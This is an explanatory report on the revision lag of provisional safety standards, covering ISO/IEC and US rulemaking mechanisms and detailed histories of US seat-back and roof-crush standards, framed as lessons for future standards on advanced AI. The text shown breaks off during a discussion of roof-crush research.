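# How long provisional safety standards last before revision, and what this means for standards on advanced AI

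## What counts as a provisional standard and how revision lag is measured

A technical safety standard is a document that sets out how to build, test or run something so that it does not injure people. It might specify how much force a car seat must withstand, how much dust the air of a mine may contain, or how a machine must stop when someone opens its guard. Regulators often need such a document before anyone knows enough to write a good one. They then base a first version on what already exists, usually industry practice or a private code, and promise to improve it. A *provisional standard* is one whose issuer states from the start that it expects to revise or replace it, whatever its official label (such as "initial", "interim", "start-up" or "technical specification").

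Some provisional standards give way to better ones within a few years, and others stay in force for decades. A standard's *revision lag* is the time from its adoption to the first substantive change in its requirements. This matters for advanced AI because governments, standards bodies and AI companies are now writing their first safety standards for it, and they too expect to revise them.

### Who writes standards, and how a private text becomes binding

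Government agencies write some standards themselves. In the United States, Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over an area such as cars or workplaces. The agency publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments and issues a final rule with the force of law. To change the rule, the agency generally has to repeat these steps.

Private organisations write many other standards. A committee of manufacturers, users, test laboratories and sometimes officials works on a draft until its members broadly agree, and the result is called a *consensus standard*. The Administrative Conference of the United States (2011), a federal body that studies how agencies work, says this process ensures public participation and transparency. In practice, serving on a committee takes time and money for travel, which a large manufacturer can spare more easily than an injured customer can.

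The two main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under their joint procedures, IEC covers electrical and electronic engineering and ISO covers the other fields (ISO/IEC, 2024). Experts draft the texts in working groups, and the members, which are national standards bodies, vote on them. The current rulebook, *Directives, Part 1*, makes consensus, which requires resolving substantial objections, an essential principle (ISO/IEC, 2026). A sizeable group of objectors can therefore slow a text down or soften it. In Europe, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) does similar work, alongside sister bodies for electrical equipment and telecommunications.

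These private documents are binding only if a law gives them force, which it commonly does in one of two ways.

In the United States, an agency can make a private standard mandatory through *incorporation by reference*. It writes a short rule that names the standard, usually a particular dated edition, and requires people to follow it. According to a draft study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (2011), the law then treats the outside text as if the agency had printed it in full in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. The agency cannot do this on its own authority, because the Director of the Federal Register decides whether the material is eligible, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Federal Register Document Drafting Handbook* (2011). The Administrative Conference counted thousands of regulations that rely on incorporation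 by reference.

When a law cites a dated edition of a private committee's standard, it still cites that edition after the committee publishes a new one. The agency has to start a new rulemaking to update the reference, and until that is finished the legal duty stays the same, even if the committee has revised its standard on schedule for decades. Nextgov's *Rulemaking process raises copyright concerns* (2011) reported that agencies can find it difficult to keep referenced standards current when groups outside government update them. The Administrative Conference of the United States also listed updating such rules among the problems that agencies frequently face.

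The European mechanism is looser. An EU law states its safety requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to fill in the technical detail in a *harmonised standard*. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product built to it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities must assume, unless someone shows otherwise, that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may take another route, but must then show that the product complies. The standard is formally voluntary, but most firms have good reason to follow it, so an out-of-date harmonised standard can steer a whole market.

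### The forms that provisional standards take

The clearest case of a provisional standard is an initial standard that a statute requires an agency to issue by a certain date, as Congress did for cars in 1966. Such a deadline leaves little time for new research, so the agency has to rely on existing texts. The wording of the statute determines whether the agency must also produce a better second version, and by when.

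An American agency can also issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the agency takes comments, on the grounds that waiting would be impractical or harmful. The agency may then revise or confirm the rule in light of the comments, but the interim version remains law if it does neither.

ISO and IEC have lighter documents for subjects that are not ready for a full International Standard. They allow a committee to publish a *technical specification* when the subject is still under development or when a draft International Standard has failed its vote, so the label does not always mean that the technology is new. A *publicly available specification* meets an urgent market need and may be a preliminary text by the committee or a document adopted from an outside organisation. Both types can contain requirements as well as advice. In February, ISO (2026) circulated a list of new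 work that includes two proposed publicly available specifications on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

The votes and time limits under the 2026 rules differ as follows. "Active members" are the national bodies that have committed to take part in the committee's work.

| Document | Vote needed to publish | Longest first period | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of active members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 5 years | The committee confirms, revises, amends or withdraws it |
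| Technical specification | Two-thirds of active members voting | 5 years | The same |
| Publicly available specification | Simple majority of active members voting | 6 years in all | The committee converts it into another type of document, or it lapses automatically |

These figures are new, and ISO's own committees have used different review intervals. ISO/TC 204's *About ISO Documents*, from the committee on intelligent transport systems, gives a review every five years for full standards and every three for technical specifications. CEN's *Review of Technical Specifications* keeps the three-year interval for CEN's own technical specifications. ISO (2026) announced that the joint rulebook would take effect on 5 October 2026, but that its "stability dates" would replace the old systematic review only from 1 May 2027. A stability date is the year until which users can expect a text to stay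 unchanged.

The change allows longer intervals between reviews. After the first period, a committee can repeatedly confirm a standard or technical specification for up to 12 years at a time, and ISO/IEC set no maximum lifetime. A text could stand for 17 years with only one review, and for 29 years with two. Only the publicly available specification has an *expiry clause*, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless someone acts.

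Committees can revise documents sooner than the limits require. The Directives allow a committee to begin a revision once the first edition has reached the stage of a formal draft for national vote, even if that edition has not yet been published. For a document that will need frequent changes, a committee can ask for a standing maintenance agency. ISO/TC 204 reports that its technical specifications typically become full standards at the first or second review, or after three to six years on its three-year cycle. This is the committee's description of its own practice, not a count, but it shows that technical specifications can work as intended.

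### Three clocks

Someone who says that a standard "took twenty years to update" may mean the time to its first review, the time to its first substantive change (the revision lag proper), or the time until every new product complies with the changed requirement.

The times to first review, revision and full compliance can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a transport ministry adopts a provisional standard in 1980 that requires bus-door latches to hold against a steady pull of 2,000 newtons, about the weight of 200 kilograms. The ministry reviews the standard in 1985, sees no urgent need for change and leaves it as it is. In 2010, after several passengers fall through a door in a rollover, it raises the requirement to 6,000 newtons and gives manufacturers until 2018 to fit the stronger latch to every new bus. The first review came after 5 years, the revision after 30, and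 full compliance among new buses after 38. An official could still truthfully report that the ministry reviewed its standard on schedule. Older buses would not be covered by the 2018 deadline, so one sold in 2017 with the old latch may still be carrying passengers in the 2030s.

Suppose the ministry had incorporated a private latch standard by reference, and the private committee raised its figure in 1992. The private text would have a revision lag of 12 years, while the lag for the legal requirement would still be 30. The legal lag usually matters more for safety, although a manufacturer may follow the newer edition voluntarily. Any comparison between standards must use the same kind of text throughout.

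The revision lag for a requirement runs from its adoption until its content changes. The date when manufacturers must begin to comply does not affect it. ISO/IEC make a similar distinction in their procedures, where a correction fixes an error or ambiguity but may not update outdated information, and a clarification may not alter any requirement. Neither ends the lag, nor does a confirmation, however thorough the review behind it. An amendment that changes one clause ends the lag for that clause only, so requirements in the same standard can have different lags.

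If nobody has yet changed a requirement, its lag is at least as long as the standard has been in force. Leaving such cases out of a comparison would be a serious mistake, because they include the slowest ones and the average lag would look much shorter than it is. The lag also doesn't measure whether a revision improved the standard. For example, if a ministry made its standard worse by cutting its latch figure to 1,000 newtons after two years, its revision lag would still be very short.

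Under the new rules, ISO gives a project 36 months to reach approval, with one extension of up to a year for an International Standard. If a committee decides to revise a standard only at the end of a five-year first period, the second edition may arrive eight or nine years after the first, even if the committee meets every deadline. A law that cites the first edition by date will lag even further.

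### Was the standard weak when adopted?

A long lag does the most harm when the first version of a standard required little, so it helps to know how strong the standard was when it was adopted. Three tests of that strength use evidence from the time, whereas people tend to judge it in hindsight.

One test is whether existing products already met the standard. If nearly every bus on sale in 1980 had a latch that held 3,000 newtons, a requirement of 2,000 changed almost nothing. Researchers can usually determine this from test results and manufacturers' comments on the proposal. It is common for a standard to require no more than existing products already achieve, and this is not always a fault. An agency that must act quickly will codify current practice, and even a low requirement removes the worst products and stops the others from getting worse.

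One can also compare the requirement with the hazard as people understood it at the time. A steady pull on a latch is a *quasi-static test*, one that applies force slowly, whereas a rollover loads the latch in a fraction of a second and twists the door frame at the same time. If accident investigators had already described this in 1980, the ministry chose a test that did not match the known danger. If they only worked it out in 1995, the ministry set the 1980 standard without knowing about the mismatch. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of when investigators understood the hazard, which is harder to gather than a pass rate.

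The last test is to compare the final text with its own draft. If the ministry had first proposed 4,000 newtons and then adopted 2,000, that would show that somebody had persuaded it to halve the figure. This is often the easiest test to apply, because drafts and comments often survive in public files. But the result is easy to misread, so the reasons given for the change matter as much as its size. The first proposal may have been an opening bid, or may have rested on a calculation that engineers later showed to be wrong, and the lower final figure may then be the better one.

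The tests can give different results for the same standard. A standard might match its draft exactly even though every product on the market passes it. Reporting which test a standard failed is therefore more informative than calling it weak.

### Weakening, obsolescence and age

*Weakening* is a deliberate loss of stringency. It can happen between draft and final text, at a later revision, or through a postponed deadline that leaves the written requirement unchanged. *Obsolescence* is a loss of protection that nobody decides on, which happens when conditions change and the text stays the same. For example, buses acquire wider and heavier doors, travel faster, and replace mechanical latches with electronic ones that the old test cannot examine. By 2005 the 2,000-newton requirement therefore protects fewer people than it did in 1980.

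Obsolescence and weakening need different remedies. A fixed review date may catch obsolescence, but it does little against weakening and may even give opponents of a strict requirement a regular occasion to attack it. Weakening can also be traced to a date and usually to an author, while the only sign of obsolescence in the files may be a series of confirmations. An intermediate case occurs when a committee confirms a text despite good evidence that it no longer works. This still counts as obsolescence because the stringency on paper has not fallen, but from that date on the committee can hardly claim that it did not know.

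A standard's age alone is weak evidence that it needs revision. Some hazards do not change. The force needed to crush a finger, for example, is the same as it was in 1970. Stability is also useful in itself, and ISO/IEC say they set stability dates so that users can rely on a document without unforeseen changes. A factory that has paid for tooling and test equipment has a fair interest in not paying again every three years for a marginal gain. In other cases, the old requirement remains as a minimum that nearly all manufacturers have long exceeded by a wide margin.

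A standard may last a long time because it still works or because of *lock-in*, the persistence of an early requirement because changing it has become costly, legally hard or nobody's duty. The standard's age doesn't show which explanation is right, so one also has to check whether the injuries it was meant to prevent continued, whether anyone had shown that a stricter requirement was practicable, and what the responsible body did when someone asked it to act.

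## Seat-back strength in US cars, 1967 to 2026

The US standard for car seats began as a provisional standard with a legal deadline for improving it. Section 103(h) of the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the Secretary of Commerce to issue initial safety standards for cars, based on existing standards, by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the Act became law. The Secretary then had to issue "new and revised" standards by 31 January 1968.

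Congress did not specify which initial standards needed revision or how much better they had to become, and it set no later deadline. After January 1968 the Secretary could amend a standard but did not have to. Any amendment, like a first version, had to be practicable, objective and needed for safety. Congress also barred states from setting a different standard for any aspect of performance that a federal standard covered, so once a federal seat standard took effect, no state could require stronger seats in the cars its residents bought.

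Officials asked the public for suggestions on 8 October 1966 and then worked from existing texts. A paragraph of one initial standard came from a federal standard of July 1966, according to *FMVSS Interpretation* (Carter, 1972), a letter from a federal official to a law firm. The seat standard, No. 207, mostly copied J879, a recommended practice that SAE, a private engineering society, had issued in November 1963. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now administers the Act, gives this history in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024).

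### The test, and whether regulators weakened it

Standard 207, published in February 1967, uses a quasi-static test on an empty seat. A machine slowly pulls the top cross-member of the seat-back frame backwards. The seat back must withstand a *moment* of 3,300 inch-pounds (373 newton-metres) about the hip point, where a seated person's hip joint would be. The moment is the force of the pull multiplied by its height above the hip point. At 535 millimetres, the height in an NHTSA worked example, the required pull is about 157 pounds, which is less than the weight of the usual crash dummy of an average man (172 pounds).

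SAE's 1963 figure was 4,250 inch-pounds, and the officials who adopted 3,300 gave no reason for the difference. The adopted figure is 22 per cent lower, but the two are not directly comparable because SAE measured the moment about a lower pivot, at the seat frame's rear attachments to the seat adjusters, under the cushion. The same pull has a larger moment about a lower pivot because it acts at a greater distance.

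A pull of 157 pounds (697 newtons) at 535 millimetres from the hip point gives the federal 373 newton-metres. The same pull would give SAE's 480 newton-metres at 689 millimetres, which would put the attachments 154 millimetres, or about six inches, below the hip point. If they were only 100 millimetres below it, SAE's version would have required about 8 per cent more force than the federal one. If they were 200 millimetres below it, the federal version would have required about 7 per cent more force than SAE's. Six inches is a plausible depth for a cushion and the frame under it, so the change may have made almost no difference, and the smaller federal number doesn't prove that anyone weakened the requirement.

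In July 1968 SAE changed J879 to match the federal value and pivot. SAE was following the regulator here, although private committees often move ahead of the law. J879 specified a pull at right angles to the seat back, whereas the federal test pulls horizontally, which takes about 10 per cent more force on a seat reclined by 25 degrees. Neither SAE nor the regulator had changed its strength requirement again by 2024.

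### A requirement that old seats already met

Regulators set a very low requirement, even if they copied SAE faithfully. Derwyn Severy, who ran crash tests at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in 1976 that production seats "substantially exceed" the federal criteria. His sample included large and small cars, foreign and domestic, and some seats were 30 years old. He also found that these seats could resist the force of an occupant only in light impacts and bent too far or came apart in anything worse.

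Engineers knew some of the relevant facts before 1967. Severy and two colleagues published results from controlled rear-end collisions in 1955, and in 1961 General Motors produced a report on how occupants move in rear impacts. Regulators could have known that a slow pull on an empty seat was a poor imitation of a crash, although the deadline gave them little chance to design a better test.

In 1969, Severy proposed a replacement standard that would require seat backs to withstand 100,000 inch-pounds, 30 times the federal figure, while rotating no more than 10 degrees. He derived the load from an average man in a rear-end crash at 30 g (30 times the acceleration of gravity). Acceleration in NHTSA's recent high-speed seat tests peaked at about 15 g. Severy had shown that the existing minimum was too low to matter, but later critics of the standard asked for much less than he did.

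### How another standard raised the minimum

The 3,300 inch-pound figure was the effective legal minimum for a year at most. In February 1968, within two weeks of the Act's second deadline, regulators published Standard 202, which required head restraints in cars built after 1 January 1969. The top of the restraint had to be at least 27.5 inches above the hip point, and the restraint had to withstand a rearward pull of 200 pounds applied 2.5 inches below its top. The seat back has to carry that load too. At the minimum height, the load's moment about the hip point is 200 pounds times 25 inches, or 5,000 inch-pounds. The restraint also had to move less than four inches under the load, so Standard 202 set a minimum stiffness, which Standard 207 does not.

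In December 2004, NHTSA raised the required height of head restraints and kept the 200-pound load, which raised the effective minimum strength of the seat back to 5,790 inch-pounds. This increase was a by-product of a rule meant to reduce neck injuries. It changed little in practice because the seats NHTSA had already tested were well above the new minimum.

The time to revision therefore depends on the requirement measured. The effective minimum rose after one year and again nearly 37 years later. The figure in Standard 207 itself was still 3,300 inch-pounds in July 2024, more than 57 years after its adoption.

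### Attempts at revision, 1974 to 2004

Carl Nash of the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, petitioned NHTSA in February 1974 for a *dynamic test*, one that reproduces the forces of a crash. The agency proposed one within weeks. A heavy barrier would strike the back of a stationary car at 48 km/h (30 mph) with a dummy in the seat. The seat would fail if its back rotated more than 40 or 45 degrees (NHTSA's 2024 notice gives both figures). The proposal would also have merged the seat and head-restraint standards.

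To support a final rule, NHTSA paid the University of New Mexico to compare rigid and yielding seats in sled tests with human cadavers. Without a head restraint, the rigid seats caused more whiplash at low speed and more *ramping*, in which the occupant slides up the seat back. The agency considered the results inconclusive. They were also of limited use for new passenger cars, which had come with head restraints since 1969.

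In 1978 NHTSA published a draft list of priorities and proposed to drop 13 inactive rulemakings, including the seat proposal. Nobody commented, and the agency ended it in April 1979. Its general reasons for dropping the 13 were that it had more important work, the problem was not large, or it could not document how large the problem was.

The next attempt began in 1989, when two engineers, Kenneth Saczalski and Alan Cantor, filed petitions. Saczalski asked for a strength requirement of 56,000 inch-pounds. Cantor asked for a rule to eliminate ramping but supplied no test for it. NHTSA granted both petitions, which committed it to opening a rulemaking but not to issuing a rule. Ford and General Motors opposed stronger seats, citing crash data. Mercedes-Benz supported an upgrade and said it already designed its seats to limit the danger from excessive bending.

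The agency received mixed evidence. A study commissioned by NHTSA found that severe crashes made up about 5 per cent of rear impacts and concluded that existing seats were reasonably safe. Transport Canada submitted 23 cases of seat-back failure, 11 of which involved an ejection. It had selected crashes in which seats failed, so its report showed what could happen but not how often.

NHTSA then spent more than a decade on tests and computer models. Meanwhile, in 1998, a petitioner named Hogan complained that car companies were using compliance with Standard 207 as a defence in court, and asked NHTSA to suspend the standard until it could be improved. Under the 1966 Act, compliance does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but a company could evidently still use it to argue that a seat was adequate. Also in 1998, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2019), a critic of the agency,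 NHTSA acknowledged on its website that the standard required "inadequate seat strength" to prevent failure in a severe rear impact.

The agency nevertheless ended the rulemaking in November 2004. In the Federal Register (2004), it said that rear impacts caused less than 2 per cent of moderate-to-severe injuries and about 3 per cent of traffic deaths, and that it could not determine how many of those injuries were due to seats. It said it needed more research, and that its public agenda was for actions it expected to take within a year or so. It did not conclude that the standard was good enough. A month later it issued the stricter head-restraint rule, for which it could estimate a benefit of 17,000 fewer whiplash injuries a year.

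The idea of a single standard for seats and head restraints dates from 1974, and by 2004 it was the agency's stated goal. A combined standard makes engineering sense because the two parts work together. But pursuing it also delayed a modest increase in the existing strength requirement, because the combined standard was much harder to develop.

### The mandate of 2021 and what followed

Saczalski petitioned again in 2014 and Cantor in 2015. Saczalski now wanted 20,000 inch-pounds, measured about the seat-back pivot, and a crash test. Cantor wanted a crash test in which the seat back rotated no more than 15 degrees. NHTSA's comparison of past proposals shows that engineers have suggested widely different figures. David Viano, a former General Motors scientist, proposed 15,000 inch-pounds in 2003, along with a cap on stiffness.

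| Source of the figure | Inch-pounds | Multiple of Standard 207 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 207 (1967) | 3,300 | 1 |
| Effect of head-restraint standard (1968) | 5,000 | 1.5 |
| Effect of head-restraint standard (2004) | 5,790 | 1.75 |
| Viano (2003) | 15,000 | 4.5 |
| Saczalski (2014) | 20,000 | About 5.4, allowing for the lower pivot |
| Saczalski (1989) | 56,000 | 17 |
| Severy (1969) | 100,000 | 30 |

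In November 2021, Congress gave NHTSA two years to publish an *advance notice of proposed rulemaking* on Standard 207. An agency uses such a notice to ask for information before it proposes a rule. Congress required a final rule only if NHTSA found that the rule would meet the conditions of the 1966 Act. NHTSA published the notice in July 2024, about eight months late. In the notice, the agency granted parts of the 2014 and 2015 petitions and described an approach with two crash tests, one at low speed for whiplash and one at high speed for seat collapse, but it proposed no new strength figure.

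In June 2026 NHTSA amended the standard, but only to delete requirements it described as obsolete, with effect from 6 July (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 207, Seating Systems*, 2026). It had proposed the deletions on 30 May 2025 and received no comments on them. Deleting obsolete requirements does not end the revision lag on seat strength, and the rule's summary mentions no increase in strength.

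### The case for leaving the number alone

The agency's defence starts from the difference between common and rare injuries. In a rear impact, the seat pushes the occupant forward. A seat back that bends absorbs energy and spreads the push over a longer time, which may protect the neck. A stiff seat back may push harder, and can throw the occupant forward if it springs back. But a seat back that bends too far may let the occupant slide out from under the belt into the rear of the car, possibly onto a child.

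Minor neck injuries far outnumber the severe injuries that a stronger seat might prevent. NHTSA estimates that rear impacts serious enough for a vehicle to need towing caused about 31,000 whiplash injuries a year between 2017 and 2020, compared with about 3,800 cases of serious or worse injury. Most whiplash occurs in milder crashes. Including these, the agency put the total at about 161,000 a year, but this figure relies on ratios from the 1980s and is very uncertain. A rule that prevented some severe injuries could do net harm if it made whiplash even slightly more common.

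The main evidence for such a trade-off is a 1997 study by Priya Prasad and colleagues. They found that injury rates were higher than in cars in pickup trucks, whose cab wall keeps the seat from rotating. On a test sled, stiffer seats also produced higher loads on the neck and lower spine. NHTSA itself points out that many of the pickups may have had no head restraints, which were not required in trucks until the 1993 model year. It also notes that a seat that cannot rotate at all is an extreme case, and so is weak evidence about the effects of a moderate increase in strength.

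The agency's other difficulty is measurement. Researchers still disagree about how whiplash happens, and the dummies most often used in high-speed rear-impact tests were designed for frontal crashes. BioRID, a dummy built for rear impacts, has a flexible spine but gives variable results. One team used it to test 18 identical seats in three sets of six identical tests, and the overall scores within a set differed by as much as 26 per cent. In another study, the usual whiplash measurements did not correlate significantly with insurance claims across all the seats studied. Since the Act requires objective standards, NHTSA would have trouble defending a pass mark based on these measurements.

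NHTSA also argues that a low minimum leaves manufacturers free to try new designs. In 1998, for example, Volvo introduced a seat that absorbs energy as it moves backwards and then rotates. Volvo's own data showed 21 to 47 per cent fewer soft-tissue neck injuries than with its earlier seats. But a higher minimum might not have prevented this design, unless it had been very high or had also severely limited rotation.

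### The petitioners' case

Saczalski and Cantor reply that real seat backs often collapse instead of yielding gently. In one paper, Saczalski reconstructed a crash in which an infant died. He put a large male dummy in the front seat of a 2004 Chrysler minivan and an infant dummy behind it. The front seat collapsed, the dummies' heads collided, and the infant dummy's head-injury score reached 3,192, against a reference limit of 390. With a much stronger front seat from a Chrysler convertible, the score was 36. NHTSA replied that he had tested only one vehicle and two seats, that the stronger seat was a rare type, and that the rear of the adult dummy's head was not designed for realistic impacts. These are fair objections to basing a national rule on his figures, but they give no reason to doubt that the minivan's seat collapsed.

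Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia studied 1,035 children in rear impacts and found that those sitting behind a front seat that deformed had about twice the risk of injury. Safety Research & Strategies reports that the researchers adjusted for crash severity. NHTSA responds that the researchers did not measure seat strength, so they could not show that weak seats caused the injuries.

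A study that NHTSA commissioned and released in 2019 suggests that carmakers could strengthen seats without adding much weight or cost. The engineering firm EDAG modelled a 2014 Honda Accord seat and found that it rotated about 40 degrees in a severe rear impact, far enough to hit the knee of someone behind. EDAG recommended a limit of 35 degrees, which it met in the model by using thicker, higher-strength steel in the frame of the seat bottom. The study simulated only this one seat.

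The most useful evidence on the trade-off comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In 2019 it tested 26 modern seats in a simulated crash that changed the car's speed by 36.5 km/h. All of them kept an average-sized male dummy in place, and all had earned a "Good" rating for whiplash protection at low speed. A seat can evidently provide both kinds of protection, at least for an occupant of that size. But the seat backs rotated by 15 to 47 degrees, so some exceeded EDAG's limit, and a heavier dummy would have pushed them further.

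NHTSA has regulated controlled yielding before. After a study of large school buses in 1974, it required their seat backs to bend within set limits under load, both forward and backward. Although cars hit from behind are a harder problem, because the forces on occupants are much greater than in a bus, the rule shows that the agency could regulate how a seat bends as well as how much load it can take.

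### Stronger seats without a stronger rule

Seats improved greatly while the strength required by Standard 207 stayed the same. Viano and colleagues found that seats with a recliner mechanism on both sides had an average peak strength of 1,970 newton-metres in 1990s models and 2,360 in 2000s models, the latter more than six times the federal requirement. These mechanisms also reduce twisting. About a third of the seats that NHTSA tested in 1998 had them, and they now appear to be much more common.

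The cause of the improvement is unclear. General Motors began a seat research programme in the early 1990s, and in 2003 NHTSA made the rear crash test for fuel systems more severe, which led manufacturers to strengthen the rear structure of their cars. Lawsuits may also have contributed. Cantor's firm says it has worked on hundreds of seat-failure cases, most of which settled before trial. Safety Research & Strategies describes Viano as the industry's favoured defence witness, so experts on both sides have a stake in the argument.

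Manufacturers can cite the improvement as evidence that they made seats safer without a mandate. Cantor says it proves that a higher minimum would be practicable and would cost little, because many cars already exceed it. His tests found seats that withstood between 2.5 and 10 times the federal load. NHTSA replied that it had known about this spread in 2004 and that Severy had seen similar variation in the 1960s. But a minimum standard exists mainly for the products at the bottom of the range, and a high average doesn't protect people sitting in or behind the weakest seats.

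## Roof strength in US cars and the option that was to expire in 1977

The federal roof standard, Standard 216, also relies on a quasi-static test and kept its original strength figure for decades, but NHTSA eventually raised it. The standard came too late to be one of the initial standards that the 1966 Act required. In October 1967, regulators first asked for comments on roofs that crush into the cabin. They proposed a test in January 1971 and issued a final rule that December, which applied to passenger cars from 1 September 1973.

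### How the test changed during 1971

In both the proposal and the final rule, a machine presses an angled steel plate onto the front of the roof to imitate the ground in a rollover. The force rises to 1.5 times the car's unloaded weight or 5,000 pounds, whichever is lower, and the roof must not give way by more than 5 inches. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wanted a stricter rule, reports in *Industry Concealment of Tests Undermined Development of Meaningful Rollover Crash Roof Crush* that other details changed.

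| Feature | January proposal | December rule | Effect on stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners tested | Both front corners, one after the other | One | Lower |
| Size of plate | 12 by 12 inches | 30 by 72 inches | Lower |
| Forward tilt of plate | 10 degrees | 5 degrees | Lower |
| Sideways tilt of plate | 25 degrees | 25 degrees | None |
| Glass | Not specified | In place, with windows closed | Lower than in a test without glass |
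| Force and crush limit | 1.5 times weight, up to 5,000 pounds; 5 inches | The same | None |

A larger plate spreads the force over more of the roof, and a smaller forward tilt puts less of that force on the front pillars. The windshield stiffens the roof in the test but usually shatters at the first impact in a real rollover. Public Citizen says a roof can lose up to a third of its strength when that happens.

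The effect of dropping the second corner is easier to measure, because NHTSA later tested 31 vehicles on both sides. In the results, published with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Roof Crush Resistance; Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2009), the second side was on average 8.4 per cent weaker than the first, and in seven vehicles it was at least 19 per cent weaker.

General Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association had asked for all of these changes in April 1971. The association argued against testing both sides of the roof because most rollovers damage only one side, cars are symmetrical, and damage from the first test would make the second unreliable. The last point was serious, and the association's successor made it again when NHTSA reconsidered two-sided testing in 2008.

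The 5,000-pound cap was in the proposal from the start. It lowered the requirement for any car that weighed more than 3,333 pounds, so the roof of a 4,500-pound car had to bear only 1.1 times the car's weight. NHTSA later explained that the cap spared manufacturers from redesigning large cars that could not meet the full requirement, and that it had believed heavy cars were less likely to roll over.

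Public Citizen also claims, citing company documents that emerged in litigation, that General Motors tested six of its models against the January proposal and only one passed. The test report is dated 5 March 1971, a month before the company sent comments that did not mention the results. Public Citizen is on one side of a long dispute, but it cites the report by number and quotes its conclusion. If its account is right, the agency chose its final test without knowing how far current cars fell short of its first one. General Motors engineers later argued that roof strength has little to do with injury, which would make the failed tests much less important.

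Even the diluted standard changed some cars, which the seat standard apparently did not. In a 1989 NHTSA evaluation, Charles Kahane estimated that it saved about 110 lives a year. Manufacturers had restyled "true hardtops", which had no pillar between the front and rear side windows, to include one. Kahane found that people who stayed inside a true hardtop in a rollover were about 15 per cent more likely to die than those in similar cars with pillars.

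### The option and its expiry date

The provisional part of the arrangement was in Standard 208, on occupant protection, which gave manufacturers several ways to comply. One was fully passive protection, which, like an airbag, requires no action by the occupant. Manufacturers that chose this option had to pass a dynamic rollover test, in which a car rolls off a moving dolly, but until 15 August 1977 they could meet Standard 216 instead.

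In May 1977 T. V. Barlow, a safety engineer at the seat-belt manufacturer Britax (Wingard), wrote to NHTSA to check his understanding that Standard 216 would become "obsolete and ineffective" after that date. J. J. Levin of NHTSA replied in June that Barlow was mistaken. Only the option to substitute one test for the other would expire. Standard 216 would remain in force as a separate standard for every passenger car except those that passed the rollover test by passive means.

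Levin's letter also explains why the expiry had so little effect. Most manufacturers complied with Standard 208 through a seat-belt option that required no dynamic rollover test, so they had never needed the substitute. After August 1977, a manufacturer could still avoid the dynamic test by continuing to fit belts.

In March 1977 the Secretary of Transportation proposed three alternatives for Standard 208. One would have postponed the option's expiry to 31 August 1980 and let manufacturers fit lap belts instead of passing the rollover test.

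An expiry clause puts pressure on an industry only if the industry uses the provision that expires. To make the dynamic test a general requirement, NHTSA would have had to add it to the belt option or to Standard 216 itself, and either step needed a new rulemaking. The agency experimented with dynamic tests by building a taller version of the dolly and rolling a series of cars from it, but the dummies moved differently from one test to the next, and the crashes were so severe that good and bad roofs were hard to tell apart. NHTSA said in the Federal Register (2001) that it had concluded that a standard based on such tests was not feasible.

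### Light trucks and the return to the strength figure

The standard at first excluded pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles. According to Public Citizen's *Chronology of 1971 Roof Strength Standard* (2008), the first petition to include them came in March 1973, when the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to cover those rated at up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded. The agency extended the standard in April 1991, but only to those rated at up to 6,000 pounds, and later postponed the deadline by a year to September 1994. The 5,000-pound cap on the force a car's roof had to withstand did not apply to light trucks, so a 4,500-pound truck had to withstand 6,750 pounds, while a car of the same weight had to withstand only 5,000.

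In 1996 a law firm petitioned NHTSA to replace the test with one that drops an inverted car on its roof. The agency granted the petition in January 1997, when it was already running its own drop tests. It found them more realistic than a slow push and more repeatable than a full rollover, but awkward, because someone has to turn the car over and hang it at a set angle. It then pressed roofs with a plate to 10 and 15 inches of crush, well beyond the legal limit, and compared the results with the drop tests. The two correlated strongly (0.94), and an equation based on the slow test predicted results at two drop heights to within about 15 per cent. This gave NHTSA a reason to keep the slow test and increase the force.

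In 1999 NHTSA corrected the test for cars with rounded roofs, such as the Ford Taurus. The old procedure had placed the plate too far back to load the roof above the front seats, so the agency moved it forward. It did not change the required force. In October 2001 the agency finally asked the public what changes, if any, the standard needed.

### Whether crushed roofs cause the injuries

A stronger roof helps only if roof crush causes injuries, and researchers disagreed for decades about whether it does. In 1975 Edward Moffatt, an engineer at General Motors, proposed that people hurt their heads and necks at the moment the roof first touches the ground. The head stops against the roof, the torso keeps falling, and the neck is caught between them. On his theory, this happens whether or not the roof then collapses, so a crushed roof and a broken neck are separate results of the same violent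 crash.

General Motors tested whether stronger roofs protect occupants by rolling Malibu cars with dummies in the front seats. It ran 16 tests, half with production roofs and half with roll cages, and published the results for unbelted dummies in 1985 and for belted dummies in 1990. NHTSA summarised the findings in its 2001 notice. For unbelted dummies, the stronger roofs did not significantly reduce head injury. Belted dummies in the caged cars had fewer potentially injurious impacts and lower average neck loads. But when the researchers compared impacts in which the roof struck the ground in a similar way, the cage gave no extra protection. They attributed all the neck loads to the torso "diving" towards the roof.

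Friedman and Nash, in *Advanced Roof Design for Rollover Protection*, concluded the opposite from the same tests, that the collapsing roof drove the head down into the neck. The four worst impacts on belted dummies all happened in cars with production roofs and averaged about 11,000 newtons. The highest force on any dummy in a caged car was 5,800. In the four impacts, the force peaked on average 23 milliseconds after the roof touched the ground. By then, they worked out from the videotapes, the torso had moved only 1.4 centimetres towards the roof, while the roof and head had moved 6 to 12 centimetres towards the torso.

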